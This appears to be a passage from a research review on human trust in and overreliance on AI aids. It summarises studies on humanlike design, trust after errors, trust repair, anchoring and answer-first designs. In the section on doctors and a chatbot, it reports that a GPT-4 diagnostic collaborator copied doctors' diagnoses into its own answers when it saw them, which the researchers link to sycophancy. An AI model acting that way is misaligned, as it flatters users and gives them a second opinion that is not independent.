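Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, measured how often people followed a robot's advice. Participants played a drone operator in 12 rounds. In each round they saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had shown. The robot gave its own answer, and participants could change theirs before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot described itself as fallible, but it answered at random, disagreeing with participants half the time regardless of who was right. Participants got no feedback that could have revealed this.

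In the first experiment, 135 people worked with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or projected on a screen. Its physical presence made no difference to how often they followed its advice. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answers 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%.

The second experiment, with 423 people online, varied how humanlike the robot was.

| Robot | Answers reversed when it disagreed | Humanlikeness (out of 5) | Intelligence (out of 5) |
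|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid that spoke and gestured | 67.9% | 2.61 | 4.00 |
| Plain machine that spoke the same words | 68.9% | 2.54 | 4.17 |
| Plain machine that answered in a text box | 65.1% | 2.30 | 3.97 |

Holbrook and colleagues conclude that humanlike interaction modestly raised trust, because their statistical model found that disagreement had a different effect with the talking robots than with the silent one. The rates at which people reversed their answers are weaker evidence. Each robot disagreed with its group about 850 times, and even if every decision were independent, chance could easily produce gaps of three or four percentage points between robots. People reversed their answers slightly more often for the talking machine than for the humanoid, so the humanlike body added nothing to the effect of the voice.

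The much larger effect was that people followed each of the three robots about two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy on these rounds fell from 65% to 41%, so they would have done better to ignore the robot. Those who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their answers more often, but its appearance made little difference to those ratings. Participants had seen each image for less than a second and were unsure of their own answers, so a confident robot could easily influence them whatever it looked like.

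The humanoid did seem to make disagreement less comfortable. People who stuck to their answer when it disagreed lost about 11 points of confidence on a 100-point scale, compared with 7 points for the text-box machine. Those who gave in to the humanoid gained 3 points, compared with 7 for the text box. Some people may have gone along with the humanoid without being convinced, as they might with a person.

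### Friendly language and stated uncertainty

Kellij and Kerstholt tested friendly language together with information about reliability in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, a study for the Dutch research organisation TNO. They showed 606 people in the Netherlands a two-minute video of an emergency worker asking a chatbot about a fire in a building. The chatbot wrote in either a humanlike or a machinelike style. Some participants were told nothing about its reliability, some read that it was about 75% correct, and some read this and also saw its statements in dark blue when it was about 75% certain of them and light blue when it was about 25% certain. All participants then rated their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 7.

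| Information about reliability | Humanlike language | Machinelike language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.97 | 4.94 |
| About 75% correct | 4.73 | 4.71 |
| About 75% correct, with coloured statements | 4.81 | 4.77 |

The style of language made almost no difference to trust, whatever participants knew about the chatbot's reliability. Those who read only that it was 75% correct trusted it slightly less than those who read nothing, but the difference was barely significant. The best predictor of trust was how intelligent people thought the chatbot was. The humanlike version seemed only a little more human than the other (3.09 against 2.86 out of 5), and participants watched someone else's conversation, which may have less effect than having one.

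The humanlike style may have made details of the emergency slightly harder to remember. People averaged 5.2 out of 7 on a short test of what the humanlike chatbot had told them, compared with 5.4 for the machinelike one. Kellij and Kerstholt suggest that the friendlier messages diluted the facts because they were longer.

### The Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model

Kellij and Kerstholt measured how much people trusted the chatbot overall, but not whether they trusted its dark blue statements more than its light blue ones. The second kind of trust would protect people from the chatbot's mistakes, and Carter and colleagues focus on it in their Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model.

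One definition of trust, narrower than Lee and See's, is a person's confidence that they can predict when a machine will make errors. A person predicts how well the machine will do in a given situation, then compares that prediction with what it does. Their confidence grows if they were right and falls if they were wrong, in which case they also revise their idea of when the machine works. With practice, a person who can tell which situations lead to errors learns to rely on the machine in the others. On this account, high reliability alone produces brittle trust, because each error comes as a surprise.

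According to the model, humanlike features improve calibration only if they help people predict errors. A face may raise trust at first, but the effect should soon fade with experience because a face doesn't show when the machine is likely to be wrong. A voice that sounds doubtful at the right moments does help people predict errors. Carter and colleagues give the example of a semi-automated car that showed a shrugging cartoon character when it was uncertain. Drivers who saw the character trusted the car more and relied on it more appropriately. The model implies that any clear signal of uncertainty would have helped, humanlike or not.

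To test this, Carter and colleagues had students identify ships through a simulated submarine periscope. The 93 students in the analysis each saw 96 images and had to name the ship's type and heading. An aid called SAM (Ship Automated Modeller, unrelated to the bank's Sam) gave a spoken answer that they could accept or replace. SAM was right exactly half the time overall: always in clear weather, half the time in haze and never in fog.

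SAM appeared as either a humanlike robot or a camera lens and spoke in one of three voices. One was a monotone. Another varied in pitch as human speech does, but at random. The third dropped in pitch when SAM was right and rose, as in a question, on whichever part of the answer was wrong. The researchers taught the students who heard this voice what the pitch changes meant.

They measured calibration with a statistic called d′ ("d-prime"), which compares how often a person accepts right advice with how often they accept wrong advice:

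d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often scores 0. Someone who accepts 85% of the right advice and 15% of the wrong advice scores about 2.1. With 99% and 1%, the score is about 4.7.

| Version of SAM | Calibration (d′) | Reported trust (average score) | Confidence in accepted advice (out of 7) |
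|---|---|---|---|
| Camera lens | 2.87 | 4.93 | 5.17 |
| Humanlike robot | 3.06 | 4.93 | 5.36 |
| Monotone voice | 2.06 | 4.55 | 4.99 |
| Random changes in pitch | 2.16 | 4.90 | 4.97 |
| Pitch that signalled errors | 4.54 | 5.39 | 5.79 |

(The rows for appearance average over the three voices, and the rows for voice average over the two appearances.)

Students who heard the informative voice were far better at deciding when to follow SAM. They also improved during the experiment, while students who heard random changes in pitch did not. Both voices that rose and fell seemed more human than the monotone, with no clear difference between them, so the useful information is a much more plausible explanation for the better calibration than the human sound.

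Students could also use the weather to predict errors, since they knew from training that SAM made more errors in haze and fog. A student who accepted every answer in clear weather, rejected every answer in fog and chose at random in haze would have scored about 1.9. Students with uninformative voices scored only slightly higher. They could have done much better by considering distance as well, because SAM's error rates at different distances imply that in haze it was right about every nearby ship and wrong about every distant one. Students with an informative voice did not have to work this out.

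However, the test favoured the voice, because SAM's pitch identified every error. A student could have judged all its advice correctly without looking at the ship. Real systems can't signal their errors so reliably. If a fraud program wrongly clears a payment in a confident tone, clerks could be more likely to let the fraud through. The experiment also didn't compare the voice with a simpler signal that wasn't humanlike, such as a coloured light, so it can't show which communicates uncertainty better.

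The comparison of appearances was weaker than the comparison of voices, because students who saw the robot did not rate SAM as more human than those who saw the lens. In a follow-up survey, 17 people who saw both pictures rated the robot as much more human. Carter and colleagues conclude that such ratings differ only when people have something to compare a picture with. Users at work usually see only one version of a system, so a humanlike picture may not make it seem more human to them either.

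### An AI with values

Describing an AI in humanlike terms can also make people rely on it less. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people in India and the United States each wrote two short texts, on topics such as a favourite food or a request to their boss for leave, while an AI suggested how to continue each sentence. Some participants first saw charts of the AI's supposed values, such as how important family, work and religion were "in its life". The researchers based these on GPT-4o's answers to questions from an international survey of values.

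The AI wrote an average of 24% of the text for participants who saw the charts at the start, compared with 36% for those who saw no charts. The reduction was smaller and not significant in two other groups, who answered the same survey about their own values before seeing the AI's. Gao and colleagues' main result, a 20% reduction in reliance, is an average across all three groups.

The evidence for the one significant result is weaker than it looks. The test appears to treat each participant's two texts as independent, although someone who accepts many suggestions in one text will probably accept many in the other. If each person's two scores were closely related, the result would no longer meet the stricter threshold the researchers set because they were making three comparisons.

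The reduction in reliance still makes sense, because an AI with values of its own may seem less like a neutral source of words and more like a person with opinions. Among participants who saw the charts, those whose own values differed more from the AI's relied on it less. But the charts also served as a warning that the AI might be biased, and a plain notice about its training data might have done the same without describing it in human terms. The charts gave little information about the quality of particular suggestions, most of which were neutral with respect to the values shown. There is also no correct way to describe one's favourite food, so the experiment can't show whether people became better at choosing which suggestions to accept.

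## Do people forgive humanlike aids more readily after errors?

A humanlike name, voice or appearance has little effect on reliance while an aid is working normally, but it could matter more after the aid makes a mistake. If a bank's screening tool clears an obvious fraud, clerks may conclude that it is broken, but if the same tool is called Sam, they may treat the error as a one-off, as they might with a colleague's.

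### The perfect automation schema

The perfect automation schema is the expectation that machines do not err, which means each error reduces trust more. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues developed the idea in the early 2000s, when they compared human and automated aids in a visual detection task. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) sets out the argument that people know they make mistakes themselves and allow for mistakes by others, but expect a machine to work perfectly. On this account, they trust the machine more at first, but when it fails, their trust in it drops below their trust in a person.

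Much of the evidence that people punish machines for errors comes from research on algorithm aversion, the reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it err. Dreslin and Baweja, in *Shoulda, Coulda, Woulda*, summarise five experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues with more than 2,000 people. A human adviser's forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than a statistical model's when predicting how well graduate students would do, and 90% to 97% more when predicting the airline passenger numbers of American states. Participants still chose to follow the human, even after seeing the model do better. One explanation, from Madhavan and Wiegmann, is that a computer has no social relationship with its user and no feelings about the result. People also forgive a colleague who seems to want to improve.

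The schema has at least two parts: high expectations of automation, and all-or-none beliefs such as "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken." *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier study that measured the two separately. They were weakly related, and only the all-or-none beliefs predicted how much trust people lost after an error.

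The prediction about humanlike aids follows if people lose trust in proportion to their disappointment:

loss of trust = sensitivity × (expected accuracy − observed accuracy)

Suppose clerks expect a tool to be right 99% of the time and a person 90% of the time, and the program they use is right 85% of the time. The program falls 14 points short of what they expect from a tool, but only 5 points short of what they expect from a person. If naming the program Sam and giving it a face leads the clerks to expect 94%, it falls 9 points short and loses about two-thirds as much trust as it would if it were presented as a tool.

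If this argument is right, Sam loses less trust only because the clerks expected less of it. But they might expect as much of Sam as of the tool and excuse its errors because they like it or think it is trying, which would lower their sensitivity. An experiment can separate the two explanations only if it measures trust both before and after the errors.

### Trust resilience

de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016), in *Almost Human*, gave the prediction its best-known test. Some researchers thought that people apply the same social rules to computers as to humans, while others thought that people respond to machines in a way of their own. De Visser and colleagues proposed that the answer depends on how humanlike the machine is. In three experiments, participants received advice from a computer, an avatar (a humanlike figure on a screen) or a person, and the advice gradually became less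 reliable.

As the advice got worse, trust fell more slowly when the adviser was more humanlike, which the researchers called trust resilience. The differences between advisers were larger when participants faced more uncertainty, perhaps because people who can't easily check advice rely more on who seems to be giving it. Humanlike attempts to repair trust after errors largely erased the differences between advisers. A plain computer that makes such attempts may therefore gain much of the avatar's advantage.

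Researchers measure resilience by how steeply trust falls as reliability drops. The table shows invented trust ratings, out of 100, for three aids whose reliability drops in four steps.

| Aid | Trust at 100% reliability | At 67.5% | At 50% | At 0% | Trust lost per 10 points of reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 90 | 60 | 45 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Better-liked computer | 100 | 70 | 55 | 25 | 7.5 |
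| Avatar | 85 | 68 | 56 | 30 | 5.5 |

People trust the better-liked computer more than the other computer at every step, but their trust in both falls equally fast, so trust in the better-liked one is no more resilient. The avatar starts with the least trust and ends with the most. Showing resilience therefore requires a statistical interaction, meaning that the effect of reliability on trust differs between the aids, and higher average trust in the avatar would not be enough.

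Trust can also fall slowly because people give an aid's earlier successes as much weight as its recent errors. If each step lasts equally long, an aid's overall record is 100% after the first step, 84% after the second, 73% after the third and 54% after the last. A person whose trust exactly matched this record would lose only 4.6 points of trust for each 10-point drop in reliability and would look more resilient than the avatar's users. When reliability only ever falls, a researcher can't easily distinguish people who weigh the whole record equally from people who forgive recent errors.

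### Sixty people and 96 foreign words

*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024) repeated the experiment with a vocabulary task. Sixty participants guessed the meaning of 96 foreign words. For each word, they guessed alone, saw an agent's recommendation, rated their trust and gave a final answer. Every participant worked with four agents: a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The agents' reliability fell from 100% to 67.5%, then 50% and finally 0%. The experiment also varied whether participants watched a video introducing the agents.

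Trust fell at different rates for different agents, but Hapsari and colleagues found little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. This seriously challenges the original result because participants could compare the agents directly, which should have made the humanlike features easier to notice.

This is not a decisive refutation, though. If the words were split equally, each agent would have had six at each level of reliability, so one lucky or unlucky answer could considerably change a person's impression. Someone who has watched one agent become useless may also expect the same of the next, whatever it looks like. The original experiments compared advisers in a different task, and resilience may need conditions, such as enough uncertainty, that a vocabulary exercise lacks.

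### Human experts and artificial colleagues

Rieger and colleagues revisited the schema itself, asking whether people still expect more of machines than of humans. In three online tasks, 823 people in total received recommendations from what they were told was an AI, a decision-support system or a human expert. They assessed loan applications, estimated how many malignant cells were in simulated X-ray scans, or judged the reactivity of containers in a simulated chemical plant. Half saw one obviously wrong recommendation and the rest saw none. All participants then rated their trust in the adviser.

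| Task | Trust in human expert | Trust in AI | Trust in decision-support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| X-rays | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 |
| Chemical plant | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 |

People trusted the human most in every task. They did not seem to expect perfection, since those who saw only correct recommendations in the loan task still put the adviser's reliability at 86%. Rieger and colleagues call this an "imperfect automation schema". Earlier studies often compared the machine with a non-expert human, which may explain why people trusted the machines more in those studies.

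The experiments provide much less evidence about forgiveness. Seeing an error lowered trust, and the loss did not differ reliably between the advisers. But each combination of adviser and error condition had only about 45 people, so one experiment could reliably detect a difference between two advisers' losses only if it was at least about 0.8 standard deviations. In the X-ray task, the error lowered trust by only about 0.3 standard deviations, so a human adviser could have lost half as much trust as the AI without the experiment detecting the difference.

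A later X-ray experiment improved on this by giving each participant perfect advice, then imperfect advice, then perfect advice again. *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023) described the adviser as an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Participants trusted the expert most, then the AI, then the novice. Trust fell after errors and recovered when the advice improved, and forgiveness did not differ between the three advisers. The ranking helps reconcile the older and newer findings, because whether people trust a machine more than a human depends on which human they have in mind. Presenting a machine as a colleague may therefore lead people to compare it with a competent colleague and trust it less from the start.

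Rieger, Roesler and Manzey also found that the preference for humans reversed when participants imagined that the decision was about them. In the loan task, for example, they were more willing to be assessed by an AI or a decision-support system than by a human. People may prefer human help when making decisions but prefer to be judged by a machine, perhaps because they expect it to be less biased.

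### Partners who start with more trust

An experiment in Japan did find that errors affected trust in an AI and a person differently. In *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners* (Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada, 2022), people did mental arithmetic or identified emotions in photographs of faces. Their partner was an AI, a social robot with a humanlike body, or a person who had supposedly answered the same questions earlier. The partner got the first 12 problems right, the next 12 wrong and the last 12 right. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 before starting and after every four problems. The analysis included 156 people, 26 for each combination of task and partner.

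Before the arithmetic task, people trusted the AI more than the person, and during the first 12 problems they trusted it more across both tasks. Trust in the two partners also changed differently after the first four wrong answers. The researchers describe the change as "lower" for the AI, which most likely means a steeper fall, since they conclude that humanlike bodies might limit both overtrust and undertrust. They reported no reliable difference in trust between the partners during the errors or afterwards. Trust in the AI therefore seems to have fallen further because it started higher, as the schema predicts.

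The robot's ratings fell between those of the AI and the person. Maehigashi and colleagues take this as a sign that a humanlike body moves trust toward the pattern seen with a person, but they report reliable differences only between the AI and the person, so the robot's intermediate position could be due to chance.

In Guo's (2026) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, participants built block structures by following in-person instructions from a human or from Navel, a humanlike robot. In the second round, the teammate gave a wrong instruction, then apologised, explained the mistake and promised to do better. Participants trusted the robot less at the start, but their trust fell more sharply after the human's mistake. Trust in the robot returned to its initial level, while trust in the human did not fully recover.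 At the end, participants were still more willing to rely on the human.

| Study | Partners | Most trusted before or without errors | Whose errors cost more trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maehigashi and colleagues | AI, humanlike robot, person | AI | AI, most likely |
| Rieger and colleagues (2023) | AI, expert, novice | Expert | No difference found |
| Guo | Humanlike robot, person | Person | Person |

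In the two studies where the loss of trust differed between partners, people lost more trust in the partner they had initially trusted more. This fits the idea that errors reduce trust by disappointing expectations, but it doesn't support a general rule that people are more lenient towards humans or humanlike machines. None of these studies compared the same machine with and without a teammate label, so their relevance to labels depends on whether a label changes expectations as much as a change of partner does.

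### What a label suggests about the cause of an error

A label can also change what people think went wrong. Candrian and Scherer (2023), in *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures*, drew on psychologist Bernard Weiner's attribution theory, which explains how people interpret outcomes. After a failure, people ask whether someone could have controlled the cause and whether the cause is stable. They expect the same failure again if the cause is stable, and have less reason to change their behaviour if it is temporary.

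In three studies, Candrian and Scherer described a system either as "AI" that learns for itself or as an "algorithmic" system that follows rules. Users responded more favourably to errors by the system called AI. They were more likely to see the algorithmic system's errors as permanent, which made them more reluctant to trust it again and less satisfied with it. This fits older findings that people consider technical faults more lasting than human ones, because a person can learn from a mistake.

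A clerk who thinks of a program called Sam as a colleague may be more patient when it misses a fraud, because they assume it will learn from the mistake. This is a better reason than friendliness to think that the word "teammate" could soften the effect of an error. The assumption is reasonable if the program does learn from corrections. But if the supplier updates it only once a year, Sam will make the same mistake next week, and the clerk's patience is based on a false belief about the software.

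The evidence applies to the label "teammate" only by analogy, and even the effect of the label "AI" may depend on the setting. Candrian and Scherer varied both the system's name and the explanation of how it worked. Rieger and colleagues also expected people to respond differently to an AI because it can learn, but found no difference in trust between the AI and the decision-support system in any of their three tasks.

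Earlier research by Madhavan and colleagues found that people lose more trust in a machine when it fails at something they find easy. A clerk might excuse a program for missing an elaborate laundering scheme but not for clearing a payment to a customer who died last year. Candrian and Scherer suggest that makers of simple systems explain why an error occurred and how hard the task was, instead of calling the system AI when it isn't.

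### Apologies, explanations and blame

Trust repair is the attempt to win back trust after an error, for example with an apology, an explanation or a promise. The evidence suggests that it has a small effect on average, even though it may seem an obvious advantage for a humanlike aid. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of 22 studies with 3,763 participants, all comparing a robot that tried to repair trust with one that did not. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

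Individual experiments can seem more hopeful. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), students rated a robot before and after a scripted failure, and again after it apologised with a sad face. The apology recovered 44% of the lost trust when the robot was delivering materials and 38% when it was gathering information. Comparing ratings before and after an apology can't separate its effect from that of time passing, whereas the studies in the meta-analysis could compare apologising with saying nothing. For information tasks, the researchers recommend adding evidence, such as a photograph of the workspace or a confidence score, so the user can check the result.

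How humanlike an aid seems may affect which explanation best restores trust after an error. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of apologies by chatbots, describes research by Kim and Song in which humanlike agents restored trust better by accepting the blame, while machinelike agents did better by blaming circumstances. If that finding applies here, Sam would regain more trust by saying that it misread the payment, and the screening tool by saying that the bank's data arrived late. But only one of those explanations can be right for a given error, and choosing the one that suits the presentation would restore trust without telling clerks how likely the program is to fail again.

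Some evidence from outside the workplace suggests that people forgive humanlike systems more readily. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* cites an earlier study in which humanlike features made a customer-service chatbot seem more honest, and customers were then more willing to forgive it for poor service. Forgiving poor service requires much less trust than following a chatbot's next diagnosis after a wrong one, so the finding may not carry over to advice with serious consequences.

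The kind of failure can matter more than whether the partner is a human or a robot. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), participants on a simulated military mission followed a virtual human or robot that warned them of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had knowingly taken the faster, riskier route. Explaining the failure as an error restored participants' ratings of the partner's ability, its concern for them and its principles, while explaining it as a choice restored only the ratings of its ability. The researchers found no differences between the virtual human and the robot.

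This could be a disadvantage of team language. Calling an AI a teammate can make it seem somewhat more capable of planning and deciding, as Harris-Watson's students reported. A clerk might then think Sam decided to let a missed fraud through, while a clerk who was given the same AI as a tool would think the filter failed to catch it. If so, an apology might do less to repair trust in Sam than in the tool. Kox and colleagues did not vary whether they called the robot a teammate or a tool, so this remains a hypothesis.

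### When resilience does harm

People who favour humanlike design point out that a clerk who abandons a good program after one bad recommendation will make more mistakes working alone. Dreslin and Baweja therefore recommend making algorithms more humanlike as one way to maintain trust, although none of the three experiments they reviewed in detail tested that approach.

Resilient trust helps only if the aid is still good. In the experiments by de Visser and colleagues, the advice got worse, so trust should have fallen. An adviser that kept people's trust anyway left that trust less well calibrated, unless they had trusted it too little to begin with. The effect of humanlikeness was also stronger when uncertainty was greater, which is when people would be least able to notice that the advice had got worse.

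The bank can work out the gain or loss. Suppose a clerk who would be right on 80% of payments alone sees the program make several errors. Over the next three weeks, with 1,000 payments a week, clerks using the tool follow it on 70%, then 50%, then 30% of payments. Clerks working with Sam follow it on 80%, 70% and 60%. Sam's resilience means that clerks follow the program on 600 more payments in total. If they choose which payments to follow at random:

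extra correct decisions = extra payments followed × (program's accuracy − clerk's own accuracy)

If the errors were bad luck and the program is still right 95% of the time, the clerks with Sam make 90 more correct decisions because of their patience (600 × 0.15). If a faulty update has reduced its accuracy to 60%, their patience leads to 120 more mistakes (600 × 0.20). Checking a sample of 20 payments would usually be enough to distinguish the two cases, since the clerks would expect to find about one error in the first and eight in the second.

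*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research by Wickens and Dixon suggesting that when an aid's reliability drops below about 70% to 75%, people may do worse with it than without it. It also notes that people often keep using a flawed aid because it saves effort for other tasks. A likeable name could give a busy clerk one more reason to keep using a failing program.

The model of Carter and colleagues implies that trust can survive an error for a better reason, namely that the person expected it. If a student knew that SAM was unreliable in fog, their trust would look resilient after errors in fog, but it would fall quickly if SAM started making mistakes on clear days.

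## Does reliance change when the AI advises, reviews or decides?

So far, the bank's program has made recommendations and a clerk has decided. The bank could instead have clerks decide and the program check their decisions, have the program write up each case for a clerk to sign, or let the program release and hold payments itself while a clerk watches. These arrangements differ in who acts first and who makes the final decision, and a manager could call the program Sam or a screening tool in any of them.

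| What the AI does | Who acts first | Who has the last word | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Either | Person | Anchoring on the advice |
| Reviews the person's draft | Person | Usually the person | Less effort on the draft |
| Drafts for the person to review | AI | Person | Approval without reading |
| Decides, and the person may overrule it | AI | AI, unless the person steps in | Approval by doing nothing |

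Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A clerk who sees an AI's "hold" recommendation beside a payment may look for reasons to hold it. When the AI reviews a person's work, the person may take less care because a check will follow. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) describes a setting in which a human adviser helps a student choose courses and an AI looks for errors, either automatically or when the adviser asks. An adviser with an automatic check may stop consulting the rule book.

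People are tempted to approve a finished draft without reading it, since approving takes a click and checking can take an hour. This habit matters more when the AI decides for itself, because its decisions go ahead even if the person does nothing. *Don't blame me* (2026), in which people monitor an autonomous delivery drone, cites research that questions whether such overseers perform as well as hoped. It also notes that limiting what overseers can do may improve safety but weakens the moral responsibility that was the reason for having a human there.

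### Dog X-rays, before and after the AI

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) isolated the effect of order by keeping the AI's output the same and changing only when people saw it. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, each examined the same 40 X-rays of dogs and judged which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's output alongside the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the same output, and could then revise it.

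The radiologists who saw the AI's answers at once agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who gave their own answers first. The gap looks small partly because most findings were absent from most images, which left little to disagree about. The gap was wider when the AI flagged a finding as present. Radiologists who saw the flag at once reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. That difference is significant only at the lenient 10% level that Fogliato and colleagues chose for their small sample.

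Their best evidence of anchoring comes from how the AI flagged findings. It put a red triangle beside a finding when its confidence reached 60%. Findings just below and just above 60% were almost equally likely to be present by the AI's own estimate, so a jump in diagnoses at that threshold would suggest that the triangle was influencing people.

| Share of findings that radiologists reported | AI 55–59% confident (no triangle) | AI 60–65% confident (triangle) | Jump |
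|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI at once | 20% | 48% | 28 points |
| Answered first | 25% | 40% | 15 points |

Radiologists who answered first also reported more findings above the line, although they had made nearly all their diagnoses before any triangle appeared. Most of their 15-point jump must therefore come from the images. The triangle seems to have added about 13 points for the radiologists who saw it from the start. A regression using the AI's whole range of confidence gives the same difference (24 points against 11), which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

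The anchoring was concentrated in less serious findings. Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately reported 76% of flagged non-critical findings, compared with 65% for those who answered first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues ran this comparison after seeing their main results, so it is tentative, but it would be reassuring if experts looked hardest when the animal's life was at risk.

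One drawback of answering first was that the eight radiologists rarely changed their answers after seeing the AI's. They revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, they were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw its answer at once. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96%. If these small differences are real, radiologists are more accurate when they see the AI's answer at once, provided the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so answering first did not noticeably slow the radiologists down.

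### Making people answer first

Making people commit to an answer became a prominent idea in research on AI advice with a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. The experiment tested cognitive forcing functions, designs that interrupt people before they can accept advice. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had to answer before seeing its suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it.

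When the AI was wrong, people using one of these three forcing designs chose the ingredient it suggested 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. The designs reduced overreliance, but bad advice still did harm. On those same meals, 49% of people with no AI found the right ingredient, compared with 27% under the forcing designs and 8% with immediate advice. Across all meals, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy (57% against 56%). The three designs performed about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a delay.

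Later results are less consistent. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that, in one-off decisions, forcing designs have reduced automatic acceptance more reliably than explanations have. It also cites a study of 373 participants in which three such designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence. The failure was clearest among participants who least enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the people who most need help from a forcing design.

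*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes hiding a language model's output from accountants until they have recorded an estimate, the evidence behind it and their level of confidence. The paper leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or entrench a mistaken first estimate.

A much larger set of decisions suggests that the second possibility is serious. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, including dermatologists looking for skin cancer and doctors looking for lesions during colonoscopies. When people's own judgement conflicted with the AI's, they adopted correct advice only 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time.

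Berger and colleagues compared AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case independently, and a second person who has not seen the AI's answer settles any disagreement. This procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong.

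A little arithmetic shows where the gain comes from. In every 100 cases there were about 21 in which the AI disagreed with the person and was right, and 13 in which it disagreed and was wrong. The number of these 34 cases that each procedure settles correctly is then:

person with advice: 0.34 × 21 + 0.80 × 13 ≈ 17.5

tiebreaker: 0.71 × 21 + 0.47 × 13 ≈ 21.0

The tiebreaker lets more of the AI's mistakes through but gains more from its correct answers, because the AI was right 77% of the time overall. Always siding with the AI would also have settled 21 of the 34 cases correctly. On these pooled figures, the tiebreaker's advantage seems to come from giving the AI more weight rather than from spotting its errors. With a less accurate AI, that extra weight would be a disadvantage.

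The procedure also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. Berger and colleagues reconstructed the procedure from judgements that people had already made, so none of them knew they were breaking a tie. A senior doctor who knows that a colleague and an AI have disagreed may look at a scan differently.

In the usual laboratory design for studying reliance, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls the judge-advisor system, people answer before they see the advice and again afterward. Given these results, experiments that use this design may understate how often people follow an AI whose recommendation is already on the screen when they start work, as it would be for most bank clerks.

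### Doctors and a chatbot that agreed with them

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic collaborator. They randomly assigned the doctors to two groups. One group could use the AI from the start. The other first answered each case with their usual references, then pasted their answers into the AI, read its response, and revised or kept what they had written.

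Answering before consulting the AI didn't improve doctors' results here either. Doctors who started with the AI scored 85% on average, and those who consulted it second scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. The second group had scored 75% before they saw the AI, so it helped them considerably. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who started with the AI did about 9 points better (p = .026).

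The trial also gives some indirect evidence on whether people try less hard when they know their work will be checked. Doctors in the answer-first group knew that the AI would respond to their work, yet their initial score of 75% was about the same as the 74% median for doctors without AI on the same cases in an earlier study. The comparison is rough because the doctors and graders were different. The doctors in the trial had also volunteered for a supervised session, so they had more reason to try hard than people doing routine work.

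The order affected the AI's answers as well as the doctors'. Everett and colleagues had told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. But in a sample of cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when it had received them, compared with 3% when it had not. The researchers link this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. A second opinion is less useful when it is influenced by the first, so having doctors answer first works as intended only if the chatbot can't see their answers. Unlike the X-ray experiment, the trial also did not hold the AI's output constant.

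### Reviewing what an AI has planned

Having reviewers answer first is harder when the AI writes a whole document, because they would have to write one too. The managers who checked the drafts attributed to ALEX-3 only had to read them. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers questions instead. Their 214 participants did writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before deciding whether the draft was ready, some answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither.

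The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Asking both sets of questions brought no clear extra benefit and may have been worse. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, however, so user preference may be a poor basis for choosing a safeguard.

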